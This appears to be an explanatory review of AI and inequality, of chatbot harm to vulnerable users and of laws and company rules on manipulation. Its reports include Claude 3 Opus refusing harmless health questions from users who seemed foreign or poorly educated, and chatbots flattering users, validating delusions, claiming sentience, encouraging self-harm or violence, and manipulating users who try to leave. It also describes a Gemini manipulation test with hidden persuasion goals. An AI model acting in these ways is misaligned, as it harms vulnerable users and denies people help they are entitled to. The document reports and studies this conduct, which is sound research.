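Even if everyone got equally good answers, some people would gain more from them, and in many workplaces the less skilled workers have gained the most. In *Generative AI at Work*, Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2025) followed 5,172 customer-support agents as their company gradually introduced an AI assistant. On average, agents resolved 15% more issues per hour. The most experienced and skilled agents got only slightly faster, and the quality of their work fell a little. In a 2023 version of the study, Brynjolfsson and colleagues put the gain for novices and less skilled agents at 34%. They suggest that the assistant taught other agents the methods the best agents already used, so the best agents had little to learn from it.

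AI can also narrow gaps between people with different schooling. Cruces, Fernández Meijide and colleagues (2026), in *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?*, gave 1,174 adults in Argentina a business problem in the form of an email from their boss. They had to work out what had gone wrong from several documents and write a reply. A random half or so could use an assistant based on GPT-4.1. Without it, the more educated group scored 0.548 SD higher. The assistant raised their scores by 0.834 SD and those of the less educated group by 1.242 SD, which left a gap of:

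0.548 + 0.834 − 1.242 = 0.14 SD

Three-quarters of the gap had disappeared. Everyone then answered questions about the problem without AI. The less educated people who had used the assistant did slightly better than those who had not, but scored 0.2 SD below the more educated people who had used it. So the assistant improved their output more than their ability to work alone. These results still count against Lund and Teel's argument that AI multiplies what people can already do and offers only modest gains to people with less education.

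The most striking result in the other direction comes from a five-month experiment with 640 small-business owners in Kenya, described in *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance* by Otis, Clarke and colleagues. Some of the owners got an AI business adviser based on GPT-4. The journal version reports no clear average effect on revenue and profit. But the adviser made owners whose businesses had been doing badly do nearly 10% worse, while owners who had been doing well may have gained more than 15%. The evidence is stronger for the difference between the two groups than for the gain among owners who had been doing well.

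The two groups asked similar questions and got similar advice, but they differed in which advice they acted on. In an invented example, two shopkeepers get the same advice from a chatbot and each follow five of its suggestions. Every good suggestion earns $10 a week and every bad one loses $10. If one shopkeeper picks mostly good suggestions and the other picks mostly bad ones, the first gains money and the second loses it.

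- The stronger shopkeeper picks four good ones and one bad one, and gains 4 × 10 − 1 × 10 = $30.
- The weaker one picks two good ones and three bad ones, and loses 3 × 10 − 2 × 10 = $10.

If an expert had removed the bad suggestions first, each shopkeeper would have gained $50. That check would have been worth $20 to the stronger shopkeeper and $60 to the weaker one.

Dang and Nguyen (2026) argue in *Verified, not generated* that the "judgement burden", the work of telling good AI output from bad, explains the opposite results. The support agents' assistant had learned from successful colleagues, so most of its suggestions were presumably sound, while the Kenyan owners had to judge open-ended advice for themselves. An agent also finds out within minutes whether a customer's problem is solved, but a shopkeeper who changes prices may not know for months whether it was a mistake.

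An experiment with management consultants supports this explanation, because it held the people and the tool constant. On tasks the AI handled well, the weaker consultants improved by 43% and the stronger ones by 17%, according to Cruces and colleagues. Dang and Nguyen report that on a task beyond the AI's abilities, consultants who used it were less likely to get the right answer than those who didn't. But the explanation may not cover every case. Cruces and colleagues also cite a study of more than 160,000 software developers in which the gains went mainly to experienced ones, even though developers can often tell quickly whether a program works.

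Dang and Nguyen tried moving the burden of checking AI output from students to a tutor. For one half of a first-year economics course, students got AI-generated podcasts, questions and study guides that a named teaching assistant had checked. Compared with the other half of the course and the previous year's students, their marks were 2.34 points higher out of 50, and about three-quarters of this gain came from the bottom fifth of marks. This is consistent with weaker students benefiting most from checked material. But no group got unchecked material, so the extra help alone might explain the gain. Students may also have taken revision time from the other half of the course, which would exaggerate the gain.

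When students had to check the AI's answers themselves in an experiment by Yi and colleagues, those from higher-ranked universities or with more prior knowledge were generally more likely to do so, to try problems first and to correct the AI's errors. Students with these habits scored higher on a later exam without AI, while those who copied the AI's answers did about as well as students who had never had access to it. The habits accounted for 14% to 19% of the advantage that students with stronger backgrounds had in a game theory course, and about 31% in a Python course, so most of the advantage had other sources.

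*Generative AI and the Productivity Divide* (2026) found that AI did not widen the gap between participants with good and bad grades, but those who were skilled at working with it gained much more than those who weren't. This is more hopeful if people can learn the skill quickly than if it depends on years of good schooling, in which case AI will mostly reproduce the old gap.

### How a gap could harden into layers

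A one-off advantage leaves a gap of fixed size, but an advantage that repeats every year compounds. Suppose Dana and an invented colleague, Omar, start out equally productive. Dana's access to AI makes her 3% more productive every year, and Omar's makes him 1% more productive. After ten years, Dana's lead is:

1.03¹⁰ / 1.01¹⁰ ≈ 1.344 / 1.105 ≈ 1.22

She is about 22% ahead. After 30 years, roughly a generation, she would be 80% ahead. If both had gained only in the first year, the gap would have stayed at 2%.

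For such a gap to become stratification, several things would have to happen, and the evidence for them is uneven.

1. *Better access makes people more productive.* Experiments support this for many tasks, though they mostly last between an hour and a few months.
2. *The advantage grows every year.* Nobody has followed users for long enough to know. One way it could happen is through early careers. Lin cites a review which found that firms adopting AI had cut junior hiring by about 13%, and someone who never gets a first job can't build on it.
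3. *The gains buy more access.* This is easy to do, since companies sell stronger models at higher prices. But no study here shows that people who profit from AI spend the money on better AI and pull further ahead.
4. *Parents pass the advantage to their children.* Chatbots are too new for direct evidence. Dang and Nguyen cite research on an earlier technology, free online university courses, in which people from richer neighbourhoods were more likely to enrol and to finish.

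The 3% and 1% in the example are therefore only illustrations. The experiments measure how much people gain from getting AI, and a 15% gain in the first year may be followed by no further gain in the second.

Researchers who write about AI and inequality are mostly pessimistic. *The impacts of artificial intelligence on environmental sustainability and human well-being* (Luna Carmeno, Domingos and O'Neill, 2026) reviewed 1,291 studies and classified 57% of those on inequality as negative overall. But over half of the studies on well-being were conceptual, with no data of their own, so the 57% reflects researchers' views more than measured effects on inequality. The search also stopped at the end of 2024.

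### Who can pay to persuade

Access can also be unequal because only some people can use AI to address many others. A user can ask a chatbot for advice, but only its owner, or a business that builds on it, can write the hidden instructions for its conversations with other people. Small open-weight models make it affordable to train a persuasive chatbot, but reaching millions of voters still takes a popular product or a large advertising budget.

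Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated advertisements in the US midterm elections of November 2026, according to Nieman Lab's *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads* (2026), which cites the journalism institute Poynter. About 90% of the advertisements came from groups affiliated with the Republican Party. The total was more than 3,000 times the 2024 figure, mainly because campaigns spent so little in 2024 (less than about $62,000, if the multiple is right).

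Fortune's *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads* (2026) describes uses of AI in advertisements ranging from substitutes for stock footage to a fabricated monologue by a Senate candidate in Texas. By 11 October, the Wesleyan Media Project had found 220 videos made at least partly with AI, more than 70% of which did not disclose its use.

These figures don't show that AI changed any votes. The $187 million paid for showing the advertisements, and without AI, campaigns might have spent much of it on showing filmed ones. A generated shot of a factory is presumably no more persuasive than a real one. To measure AI's effect, researchers would have to randomly assign voters to see either an AI-made advertisement or a conventional one with the same budget and message. AI could also help poorer candidates, who can now make a decent video for very little, although they would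 still have to pay for people to see it.

### Reasons to expect the gaps to shrink

ChatGPT gained more than a billion weekly users in about four years, and most of them presumably pay nothing. Free chatbots aren't the best available, but people who could never afford a lawyer or a private tutor would often have no help at all without them. Lund and Teel, who are generally worried about inequality, accept that AI gives people with modest means legal, medical and financial knowledge that used to require an expensive professional.

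Prices have also fallen quickly for any given level of ability. Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2025* calculated that the cost of using a model as good as GPT-3.5 on a standard test fell from $20 to $0.07 per million tokens between November 2022 and October 2024. Open-weight models add to the pressure on prices. The best of them are only some months behind the leading commercial models, and nobody who has downloaded one needs a subscription or a company's continued permission. (Running the larger ones takes expensive hardware, so in practice many people would still pay someone to do it.)

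*Should AI Become an Intergenerational Civil Right?* (Crowcroft, Sofia and colleagues, 2025) argues that shortages of energy and network capacity will lead companies to restrict free use, and notes that the EU's AI Act gives citizens no right of access to AI. Shortages are a real possibility, as the price of memory chips shows. But the paper's estimate of future demand assumes that 1.47 billion phones will each send 60 AI requests a second at the same time, which seems far too high.

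Cheap access to AI helps most when people need an answer that is good enough. A free chatbot may explain a lease to a tenant perfectly well, whatever model the landlord uses. But if the two end up in a dispute, it matters whose model is better, and yearly improvements to the tenant's free model won't help much if the landlord's improves just as fast.

The size of the gap also depends on the length of the delay. Suppose productivity depends only on the model someone uses, and Omar always gets Dana's model two years late. If both improve by 3% a year, Dana's lead settles at about 6% (1.03² ≈ 1.06). The gap would keep widening only if the delay kept growing, for example because companies or governments held back more of the strongest models, or if Omar never learned to use the models as well as Dana does.

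## Children, people in distress and others at greater risk

People who use the same model with equal skill can still face very different risks. Four conditions make someone easier to mislead. The first is judgment that is still developing, as in a child, or impaired by illness, drugs or lack of sleep. The second is isolation, which leaves a person with nobody around to question a new belief. The third is urgent need, which leaves less time for checking and makes a hopeful answer more welcome. The fourth is having no one else to ask, so that the person can't compare the chatbot's advice with anyone else's or easily do without it.

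Some of these conditions, such as a learning disability or schizophrenia, can last for years, while others are temporary. Dana, the accountant, is hard to fool on most days, but late at night, after a quarrel with her manager, she is tired and alone, and wants an answer before morning. The bioethicist Florencia Luna has proposed thinking of vulnerability as layers that circumstances add and remove, rather than as a fixed label. A company can ask users their age, but it can't know in advance which of them will be sleepless and frightened on a given night.

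### Two documented delusions

The standard manual of psychiatry defines delusions as fixed beliefs that don't change in light of conflicting evidence. In 2025 the New York Times reported on two men who developed beliefs like these while talking to ChatGPT.

Eugene Torres, a 42-year-old accountant in Manhattan, had used an AI chatbot for spreadsheets and legal advice. In May 2025 he began discussing with it the idea that reality is a simulation, according to The Star's *They asked an AI chatbot questions. The answers sent them spiraling* (2025), which carried the Times report. Longreads (2025) quotes a reply in which the chatbot told him that the world "was built to contain you". He came to believe that he was trapped in a false universe, though he had no history of mental illness that might explain this. Chandra and colleagues recount that he took more ketamine and cut ties with his family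 on the chatbot's advice.

Allan Brooks, a 47-year-old recruiter near Toronto, started by asking ChatGPT to explain pi after a video his son wanted him to watch made him curious. According to DT Next's *Chatbots can go into a delusional spiral. Here’s how it happens*, a reprint of the Times report, he spent 300 hours in conversation over 21 days and came to believe he had found a formula that could break the encryption protecting global payments. He wrote to security agencies to warn them. He asked ChatGPT for a reality check more than 50 times, and each time it reassured him.

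Brooks told his friends about the theory, but none of them could judge the mathematics, and some got caught up in the idea too. He stopped believing it after he typed a description of the whole theory into another chatbot, Google's Gemini, which put the chance of its being true at close to zero. Gemini apparently did better because it had not seen the earlier conversation. When the reporters gave Gemini and Claude excerpts from the middle of that conversation, both went along with the story much as ChatGPT had.

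Afterwards, Brooks had suicidal thoughts and felt deeply ashamed, according to Michigan Public (2026). A psychiatrist who read hundreds of pages of the transcript saw signs of a manic episode with psychotic features, and thought Brooks's cannabis use was significant. Brooks says he had smoked cannabis for decades without trouble. His therapist did not think he had been psychotic or clinically delusional.

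Gruber (2025), a technology writer, objects that the report on Torres has plenty of evidence that ChatGPT fed his delusions but none that it caused them. This is a fair objection to a single case, because nobody can observe how Torres would have fared that spring without the chatbot. Showing whether chatbots cause delusions requires evidence from many patients.

### How often clinicians see it

John Torous, a Harvard psychiatrist who specialises in psychosis, says in Harvard Gazette's *What to make of ‘AI psychosis’?* (2026) that he expected a wave of patients whose psychosis was linked to AI but never saw one. By contrast, a psychologist at Vanderbilt University Medical Center reported seven patients in one year whose delusions grew after long conversations with AI, according to Becker's Behavioral Health's *Clinicians link AI chatbot use to patient destabilization*. That report summarises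 a New York Times survey of more than 100 therapists and psychiatrists, and those who had seen such cases may have been more likely to respond.

Medical records and company data give three rates, which measure different things.

| Source | Who was counted | What was counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vanderbilt, December 2022 to April 2026 | 215,712 mental health patients | Psychosis linked to chatbot use (28 people) | 0.013% |
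| Central Denmark, September 2022 to June 2025 | Nearly 54,000 psychiatric patients | Any apparent harm from chatbots (38 people) | 0.07% |
| OpenAI | ChatGPT's users in a given week | Possible signs of an emergency involving psychosis or mania | 0.07% |

The Vanderbilt study, by Zachary Bergson and colleagues in *JAMA Psychiatry*, is the best 2026 evidence from clinics. Psychiatric News' *AI Psychosis More Common in Patients in Their First Episode* (2026) reports that 61% of the 28 patients were in their first episode of psychosis. In 64% of the cases, the chatbot made existing symptoms worse, and it rarely brought on new ones. Patients in a first episode can already have symptoms because the episode often builds up over months before anyone diagnoses it. Someone whose thoughts have started to feel strange may go to a chatbot for an explanation. A rule that protected only people with a known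 psychotic illness would have missed most of these patients.

Twenty-four of the 28 cases (86%) came after OpenAI released GPT-4o, a notably sycophantic model, in May 2024, though that period made up about 57% of the study period. The model may have caused the increase, but the number of users was also growing fast, and doctors were learning to ask about chatbots.

Both hospital studies are limited to what staff wrote down. Søren Dinesen Østergaard, who led the Danish research, calls its cases "the tip of the iceberg" in Aarhus University's *New research*, but he accepts that the study does not prove causation.

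*Characterizing the spiral* points out that OpenAI's figure of 0.07% comes to more than half a million of ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users. But the World Health Organization estimates that about one person in 300 has schizophrenia. If ChatGPT's users were typical, about 2.7 million of them would have it even if chatbots had no effect on anyone. The OpenAI figure shows how many people in trouble use ChatGPT, which is a good reason to care how it answers them, but it doesn't show what caused their trouble.

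### What the conversations look like

*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) examines the chat histories of 19 people who said a chatbot had harmed them psychologically. A model labelled all 391,562 messages. More than 70% of the chatbots' messages were sycophantic (the paper's introduction gives 80%). In 37.5% of their messages, the chatbots told users that they or their ideas had grand significance, and in 21.2% they presented themselves as sentient. After either the user or the chatbot expressed romantic interest, the conversation went on for more than twice as long as it did after other messages.

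Because the stakes were high, two researchers read every message that the model had flagged for suicidal or violent thoughts. They upheld 69 of the 81 flags for suicidal thoughts and 82 of the 133 for violent thoughts, so the automated labels call for some caution. When users expressed suicidal thoughts, the chatbots discouraged self-harm or mentioned outside help 56% of the time, and encouraged or facilitated self-harm 10% of the time. When users expressed violent thoughts, the chatbots discouraged violence 17% of the time and encouraged it 33% of the time, though one passage of the paper also gives the figure for encouragement as 17%.

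These percentages describe spirals but don't measure how common they are, because people joined the study after being harmed and the researchers dropped logs without signs of delusion. About four-fifths of the chats were with GPT-4o. Newer models seem better but not safe. JAMA Network's *Evaluation of large language model chatbot responses to psychotic prompts* (2026) found that all three versions of ChatGPT tested often gave inappropriate or only partly appropriate replies to such prompts. GPT-5 did better than the free product, which poorer people at risk of psychosis are more likely to use.

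### Cause, trigger or theme

People's delusions have long involved the technology of their day. A 1919 paper described patients who believed that a machine was controlling them, in one version through invisible wires attached to the bed. *AI psychosis is not a new threat* argues that the new cases are a familiar illness in a new form, but accepts that a machine that replies makes it easier to collude with a delusion. Besides the 28 patients above, another 28 in the Vanderbilt records had delusions about AI, with no evidence that they had used a chatbot.

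Torous and his colleagues sort the cases by the chatbot's role: catalyst (it sets off symptoms in someone with no history of psychosis), amplifier, co-author of a harmful plan, or object of the delusion. The underlying question is what would have happened to the person without the chatbot.

| Role of the chatbot | Without it | What would point to this |
|---|---|---|
| Cause | The person stays well | No earlier symptoms or family history; symptoms follow heavy use, fade when it stops and return when it resumes |
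| Trigger | The person stays well until some other shock | A known vulnerability, and an episode soon after a burst of use, as might follow a strong drug or a breakup |
| Theme | The same illness, about something else | Symptoms older than the chat logs; the delusion persists or changes subject once the phone is gone |

An amplifier falls between these rows, since the illness would exist anyway but in a milder form.

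Real cases rarely fit one row of the table. *You're Not Crazy* describes a woman with no earlier psychosis who became delusional during heavy chatbot use, recovered in hospital, went back to ChatGPT and relapsed about three months later. This fits the pattern expected if the chatbot was a cause, but in the meantime her psychiatrist had also stopped her antipsychotic and restarted a stimulant, and she had slept badly while travelling. Any of these could have caused the relapse on its own.

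A chatbot could also help bring on psychosis through lost sleep, without convincing the person of anything, for example by keeping them up for four nights with a make-believe romance. In that case, helping the person sleep would do more good than changing the model's outputs.

Psychiatrists at the University of California, San Francisco, call the problem one of "chicken and egg" and hope that patients' chat logs will help (*Psychiatrists hope chat logs can reveal the secrets of AI psychosis*, UCSF). The logs are dated, so researchers can check whether strange ideas appeared before or after the heavy use. Population figures would help too, because if chatbots often caused psychosis in healthy people, first episodes should have become more common since 2023, especially among the heaviest users. Torous didn't see such a wave, which counts against a large effect of this kind. For now, there is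 fairly good evidence that chatbots worsen some people's delusions, but only a handful of disputed cases suggest that they cause psychosis in people who would otherwise have stayed well.

In *Hallucinating with AI* (2025; published in *Philosophy & Technology* in 2026), the philosopher Osler argues that a person and an AI can form false beliefs together, so the usual picture of a machine that produces errors and a person who accepts them is misleading. The paper relies on the theory of distributed cognition, on which thinking can be spread across a person and their tools. Someone who keeps their memories in a notebook partly remembers with it, so if it contains a wrong address, their memory is wrong. A chatbot can introduce errors in the same way, but unlike a notebook, it can also agree with a false belief the person already holds and add to it. Osler argues that in such cases people hallucinate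 *with* the AI, and gives the example of Jaswant Singh Chail, who entered the grounds of Windsor Castle in 2021 intending to kill the queen, after a chatbot had affirmed his idea of himself as an assassin.

"Hallucinate" is an imprecise word for this, since psychiatrists use it for perceiving things that aren't there, but the argument fits the Brooks case. Neither he nor ChatGPT had the theory at the start, and checking individual replies for errors would not have shown how it developed. The argument doesn't settle whether the chatbot was the cause, because a person who builds a delusion with a chatbot might have developed one without it.

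### Children and teenagers

Ofcom, the UK's communications regulator, published *Artificial Intimacy*, a report on AI companions, in 2026. *How AI Chatbots Could Shape Children's Beliefs and Behaviour* (Children of the Digital Age, 2026) reports that Ofcom research from November of that year found that 81% of UK children aged 8 to 17 had used a chatbot in the previous six months. In Ireland, the charity CyberSafeKids found that 55% of children aged 8 to 12 had used one. About one in five American teenagers gets news from chatbots.

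Estimates of more intimate use depend on what the survey asks. Moore and colleagues cite surveys in which 13% of US teenagers used AI for emotional support and 52% regularly used it for companionship. The second figure comes from a 2025 survey by the advocacy group Common Sense Media, which defined companions broadly. In that survey, about half of teenagers distrusted companions' information or advice, and 80% of users spent more time with real friends than with companions. Still, 31% of users found the conversations at least as satisfying as those with friends.

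No experiment here measures how chatbots affect children's beliefs. Children of the Digital Age describes the nearest evidence, a test by the Institute for Strategic Dialogue. Researchers posing as users brought antisemitic, misogynist or anti-migrant ideas to ten systems and graded 1,800 replies. About one in 30 replies from mainstream chatbots was high-risk, usually because it reinforced a conspiracy theory. If such replies came at random, a ten-reply conversation would contain at least one 29% of the time (1 − (29/30)¹⁰). They probably come in clusters, so the true share is likely lower, but risk rose as conversations went on. Dedicated companion chatbots did worse than general assistants.

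Clinical cases involving children are as hard to interpret as those involving adults. *Digital Echo Chambers* (Aquilina, 2026) reports on a 13-year-old girl who arrived at a London hospital hearing voices and with delusions of grandeur. Her parents had found thousands of chatbot messages, some suggesting that she had supernatural powers. She had also had a cold and total insomnia for a week, with a fever and fluctuating confusion, so a physical illness could have contributed.

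The best-known lawsuits concern two teenagers who died by suicide. Sewell Setzer III, 14, used the companion app Character.AI, and Adam Raine, 16, used ChatGPT. A federal judge allowed the Setzer case to proceed in May 2025, and in January 2026 Character.AI and Google agreed to settle with his mother and several other families. Raine's parents sued OpenAI in August 2025. Seven more suits against the company followed that November, alleging dependency, delusions and suicide. *Man vs. Machine* (Milton, 2026) reports that Brooks is also suing OpenAI. Settlements spare families a trial, but they also mean no court rules on whether the chatbot caused the death.

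### Lonely adults

People may talk to chatbots more because they are lonely, and may also become lonelier by doing so. Fang and colleagues (2025), a team from MIT and OpenAI, tried to separate these two effects in a four-week trial with 981 adults, who exchanged more than 300,000 messages with ChatGPT. The researchers randomly assigned people to text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice, and to personal, impersonal or free conversation.

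These assignments made little consistent difference, but people who chose to use the chatbot more each day ended up lonelier, more emotionally dependent on it and less sociable with other people. The trial didn't randomly assign the amount of use, so this finding is a correlation. People who were having a bad month may have talked to the chatbot more. A trial that randomly capped some people's daily time would be a better test. The study also had no group without a chatbot, so it can't show whether having one was better or worse than having none.

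Shorter studies are more encouraging. De Freitas and colleagues, a group led from Harvard Business School, found that talking to an AI companion reduced loneliness immediately afterwards about as much as talking to another person, and more than watching videos. The effect recurred each day for a week. The shorter and longer studies could both be right, since a conversation can relieve loneliness for an evening without giving someone more friends by the end of the month. Companion apps also have a commercial interest in keeping users talking, and Moore and colleagues cite research showing that some use emotional manipulation when a user tries to say goodbye.

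### Older people and fraud

In the cases so far, the harm came from the user's own chatbot, but fraudsters can also use chatbots to write to other people. In 2025 the news agency Reuters and Fred Heiding, a researcher at Harvard, sent phishing emails written by chatbots to 108 older volunteers, and about 11% clicked on a link. With so few people, the true rate could be anywhere from roughly 6% to 18%.

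The test shows that ordinary chatbots can write messages that get some older people to click, though clicking is only the first step towards losing money. It doesn't show that older people are easier to deceive than younger people, or that chatbots deceive them better than human fraudsters do, because it had no younger volunteers and no emails written by people. Messages written by chatbots cost almost nothing to produce, so a fraudster can profit even if few of them succeed. An older person who lives alone may also have nobody to show a suspicious email to.

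### Help for people with no one else to ask

The people most at risk of harm from chatbots are often those who could benefit most from them. Chatbots are free and available at any hour, and they will check suspicious emails, though they will write them just as readily. In the Danish records, some patients used chatbots to understand their symptoms or to feel less alone. Moore and colleagues cite a randomised trial in which adults with depression, anxiety or eating disorders improved more with a therapy chatbot than people on a waiting list did. The trial doesn't show that the chatbot matches a therapist, but for many people the realistic alternative is waiting. Østergaard says he is "not impressed by the trials conducted so far".

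Some researchers see possible uses for AI even in psychosis. They propose that a predictable, friendly AI could draw a patient's attention away from threatening voices (Managed Healthcare Executive, 2025). The idea is untested, and they also worry about delusions, but they do not recommend that patients avoid AI.

Treating people as "vulnerable" can itself harm them. Drug researchers long kept pregnant women out of trials to protect them, so doctors still know too little about which medicines are safe in pregnancy. A chatbot that turned away everyone who mentioned a diagnosis would likewise protect some people but leave others without help, and still others would learn to hide their illness. Something similar has happened by accident with Claude 3 Opus, which refused more questions from users who seemed foreign and poorly educated, including harmless questions about health.

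The objection is weaker for some features than for others. A 13-year-old loses something valuable if she can't get an explanation of her symptoms, but very little if the chatbot won't tell her that it loves her. The decision is harder for adults, because some want a chatbot that says it loves them and are doing well with one.

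## Laws, company rules and design changes that limit harmful influence

Lawmakers can write a clear rule against chatbots sending sexual messages to children. Manipulation in general is harder to forbid, because it can look like advice or argument in a transcript.

### The EU's ban on manipulation

The European Union's AI Act is the first law anywhere to draw red lines for AI, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*. Two of the bans in Article 5 concern influence. One covers manipulative techniques. The other covers systems that exploit a person's age, disability or socioeconomic situation to influence their behaviour, as Andrews explains in *First EU AI Act provisions now in effect*.

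To apply the first ban, a regulator has to show four things:

1. The system used a subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive technique.
2. The aim or effect was to distort someone's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision.
3. The person therefore took a decision that they would not otherwise have taken.
4. The decision caused significant harm or was reasonably likely to.

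Suppose the recruitment agency had instructed its "career assistant" to exploit Dana's tiredness until she resigned at midnight. The system prompt would be good evidence of the technique, and her lost salary would be evidence of harm. It would be hardest to prove that the technique caused her resignation, because she was already unhappy and might have resigned anyway. If the agency had tried the instruction on some users and not others, its records could provide better evidence of this than her transcript.

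Much of the influence that researchers have measured falls outside these bans. Eight weeks of covert argument about a basic income barely changed people's opinions and led to no obvious harm. A model that learned from user ratings to flatter people may not be "purposefully" manipulative. The second ban doesn't require a manipulative technique, but it still requires significant harm, and its list of vulnerabilities leaves out loneliness and lack of sleep.

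Both bans have applied since 2 February 2025. *Prohibited practices*, a page by the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, says that regulators must judge each case on its facts and that the European Commission's guidelines are not binding. Sources disagree about when enforcement could begin. The Future of Privacy Forum gives August 2025, but a European Commission report gives 2 August 2026 and adds that member states were still choosing their national authorities. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

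The Commission's AI Office also gained powers in August 2026 to demand documents and access to models (Wilson Sonsini, *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins*, 2026). Its evaluation unit had 36 staff at the time (Stan, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, 2026). In November, member states compared their experience with prohibited practices, and an advisory body discussed AI companions as a possible topic (Uuk, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, 2026). The Commission questioned OpenAI and Anthropic that month about safety incidents, not manipulation. No regulator appears to have published a decision against a chatbot under either ban, so the bans' effect on companies is unknown.

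Lawmakers can act faster against a product that is easy to recognise. A ban on apps that make fake nude images of real people took effect on 2 December 2026, according to the European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026).

### Rules on companion chatbots

California's law on companion chatbots, SB 243, took effect in January 2026. Companies must have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts, and must tell users that they are talking to an AI if a reasonable person could mistake it for a human. When a company knows that a user is under 18, it must suggest a break at least every three hours and must take steps to prevent sexually explicit content. People harmed by a violation can sue.

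The law doesn't stop a chatbot from telling a 13-year-old that it loves her. No one seems to have tested whether the reminders help. Allan Brooks would have had four or five a day during his three weeks with ChatGPT if the rule had covered adults, but even the reality checks he asked the chatbot for did not free him from his delusion. In November 2025, Character.AI went further than the law by ending open-ended chats for users under 18. This protects them from its companions but also removes any comfort the companions gave them.

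Simmons & Simmons' *AI View* (2026) describes a proposed US federal law on AI systems that interact with children. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which protects consumers, would enforce it. The law would give legal protection to companies that acted in good faith, followed the FTC's guidance and met recognised standards for checking ages.

The FTC can already act against unfair or deceptive business practices. In September 2025 it ordered seven companies to explain how they assess the effects of companion chatbots on children. In October 2026 it confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible consumer protection violations, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026). Neither inquiry is a finding that a company broke the law. The FTC's power is also better suited to policing broken promises than harmful influence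 in general. A company may be deceiving customers if it advertises frank advice and its product flatters them, but the case is weaker if it never promised frank advice.

### How companies treat manipulation as a risk

AI companies publish safety frameworks that list the dangerous abilities they test for before releasing a model. The companies disagree about whether to include manipulation.

Google DeepMind added a threshold for harmful manipulation to its *Frontier Safety Framework* in September 2025. In the current version (2026), a model reaches the threshold if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior in identified high stakes contexts" and could reasonably cause severe harm as a result. The company calls this threshold exploratory and recommends less security for it than for automated AI research, its most sensitive category, because it expects harm from manipulation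 to develop more slowly and society to be able to defend itself.

Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) states that Gemini 3 Pro was more manipulative than a comparison without AI but no more so than earlier models, and that it stayed below the level that triggers closer review. Yet in experiments by Costello and colleagues, the same model raised people's belief in conspiracy theories by making mostly false claims. The two results are compatible because the threshold concerns severe harm on a large scale, and a model can mislead many individual users without reaching it.

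Google DeepMind can still judge a model acceptable for release if it reaches the threshold. Among other factors, the company may consider whether rivals already offer a similarly capable model with weaker safeguards. If every company reasoned this way, each could cite the others' releases to justify its own. According to an outside review, *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, the framework still relies on internal judgment with limited external accountability. However, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) includes independent external testing for manipulation.

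OpenAI, by contrast, stopped tracking persuasion as a risk category in April 2025. Persuasion had been one of four such categories in the company's first framework, from 2023. OpenAI planned to rely instead on its rules for model behaviour, limits on political campaigning and lobbying with its tools, and investigations of misuse. These investigations start only after someone has noticed a problem, whereas a tracked category requires a test before release.

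Anthropic acknowledged the risk of highly persuasive models in its 2024 framework but considered it too poorly understood to justify a commitment. xAI does test for this risk, according to its *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026).

Companies also write down how their models should treat users' judgment. OpenAI's October 2026 Model Spec lists "human agency" among five values. In its January 2026 constitution for Claude, Anthropic says it hopes Claude will help people be "smarter and saner by their own lights". It also tells Claude that something has probably gone wrong if Claude would be uncomfortable disclosing how it is influencing someone.

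This test works well against a hidden slant but less well against replies that users request. In most of the conversations that Sharma and colleagues flagged, the user had asked for a verdict or a finished message. The Model Spec treats a user's instructions as ordinarily the clearest sign of what they value, so a chatbot that follows it has to decide whether Dana's midnight request for a furious letter is an exception.

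### How a manipulation test works

Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, describe the method behind Google DeepMind's results. They ran nine studies of Gemini 3 Pro with 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India. The studies followed the same steps:

1. Participants gave their view of a public policy, divided an imaginary sum between a safe fund and a risky one, or chose between two food supplements.
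2. About a third of them read one-sided information cards. The rest had at least five exchanges with Gemini, which had a hidden goal of promoting one side. In one version, it also had instructions to use manipulative techniques, such as appeals to fear or guilt. In the other, it had instructions not to deceive.
3. Everyone gave their view again.
4. Everyone had a chance to act on it, by signing a petition or asking to see an adviser, and by giving up or risking part of their bonus payment.

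The researchers invented the charities, funds and supplements, and told participants so afterwards. The table gives percentages calculated from the published counts. "Changed sides" covers only people who initially opposed the side being promoted.

| Outcome | Cards | Gemini with a hidden goal | Gemini told to manipulate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changed sides, policy | 31% | 46% | 49% |
| Changed sides, finance | 35% | 62% | 65% |
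| Changed sides, health | 46% | 41% | 55% |
| Committed money, policy | 12% | 15% | 15% |
| Committed money, finance | 52% | 60% | 62% |
| Committed money, health | 10% | 10% | 11% |

The effect on money was statistically significant only in finance. Gemini did worst on health, where participants found it repetitive. The cards were also unusually persuasive there, perhaps because they looked like reviews from other customers. Results in India differed from the other two countries on most measures, so a test on Americans is weak evidence about users elsewhere.

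Another model checked the policy conversations for eight manipulative techniques. It found at least one in 30.3% of Gemini's replies when Gemini was instructed to manipulate and in 8.8% when it was given only the hidden goal, but Gemini changed people's views on policy about equally often in both cases. Appeals to fear and guilt were associated with less change, while blaming an outside group or casting doubt on other sources was associated with more. Training a model to avoid all eight techniques might therefore make it more respectful without making it less persuasive. The counts are approximate because the grading model was right on 95% of clear examples but only 57% of a set of difficult ones.

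The main weakness is that the test counts any change of mind. Someone who moved money to the safe fund because Gemini explained the risks well counts the same as someone who moved it because Gemini frightened them. Akbulut and colleagues acknowledge this and call the measure "persuasive efficacy". They also can't ethically cause the significant harm that Article 5 requires for a violation, so a regulator could treat the test results as a warning about a model but not as proof that it broke the law.

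### Changes to training and design

Laws and frameworks mostly forbid or measure influence. Product changes can act on the channel through which the influence occurs, and experiments have tested at least one such change for each of the five channels.

| Channel | Change | Result | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Argument | Telling GPT-4o to make only accurate claims | Its effect when promoting conspiracies fell by about two-thirds | Selective use of true claims still persuades |
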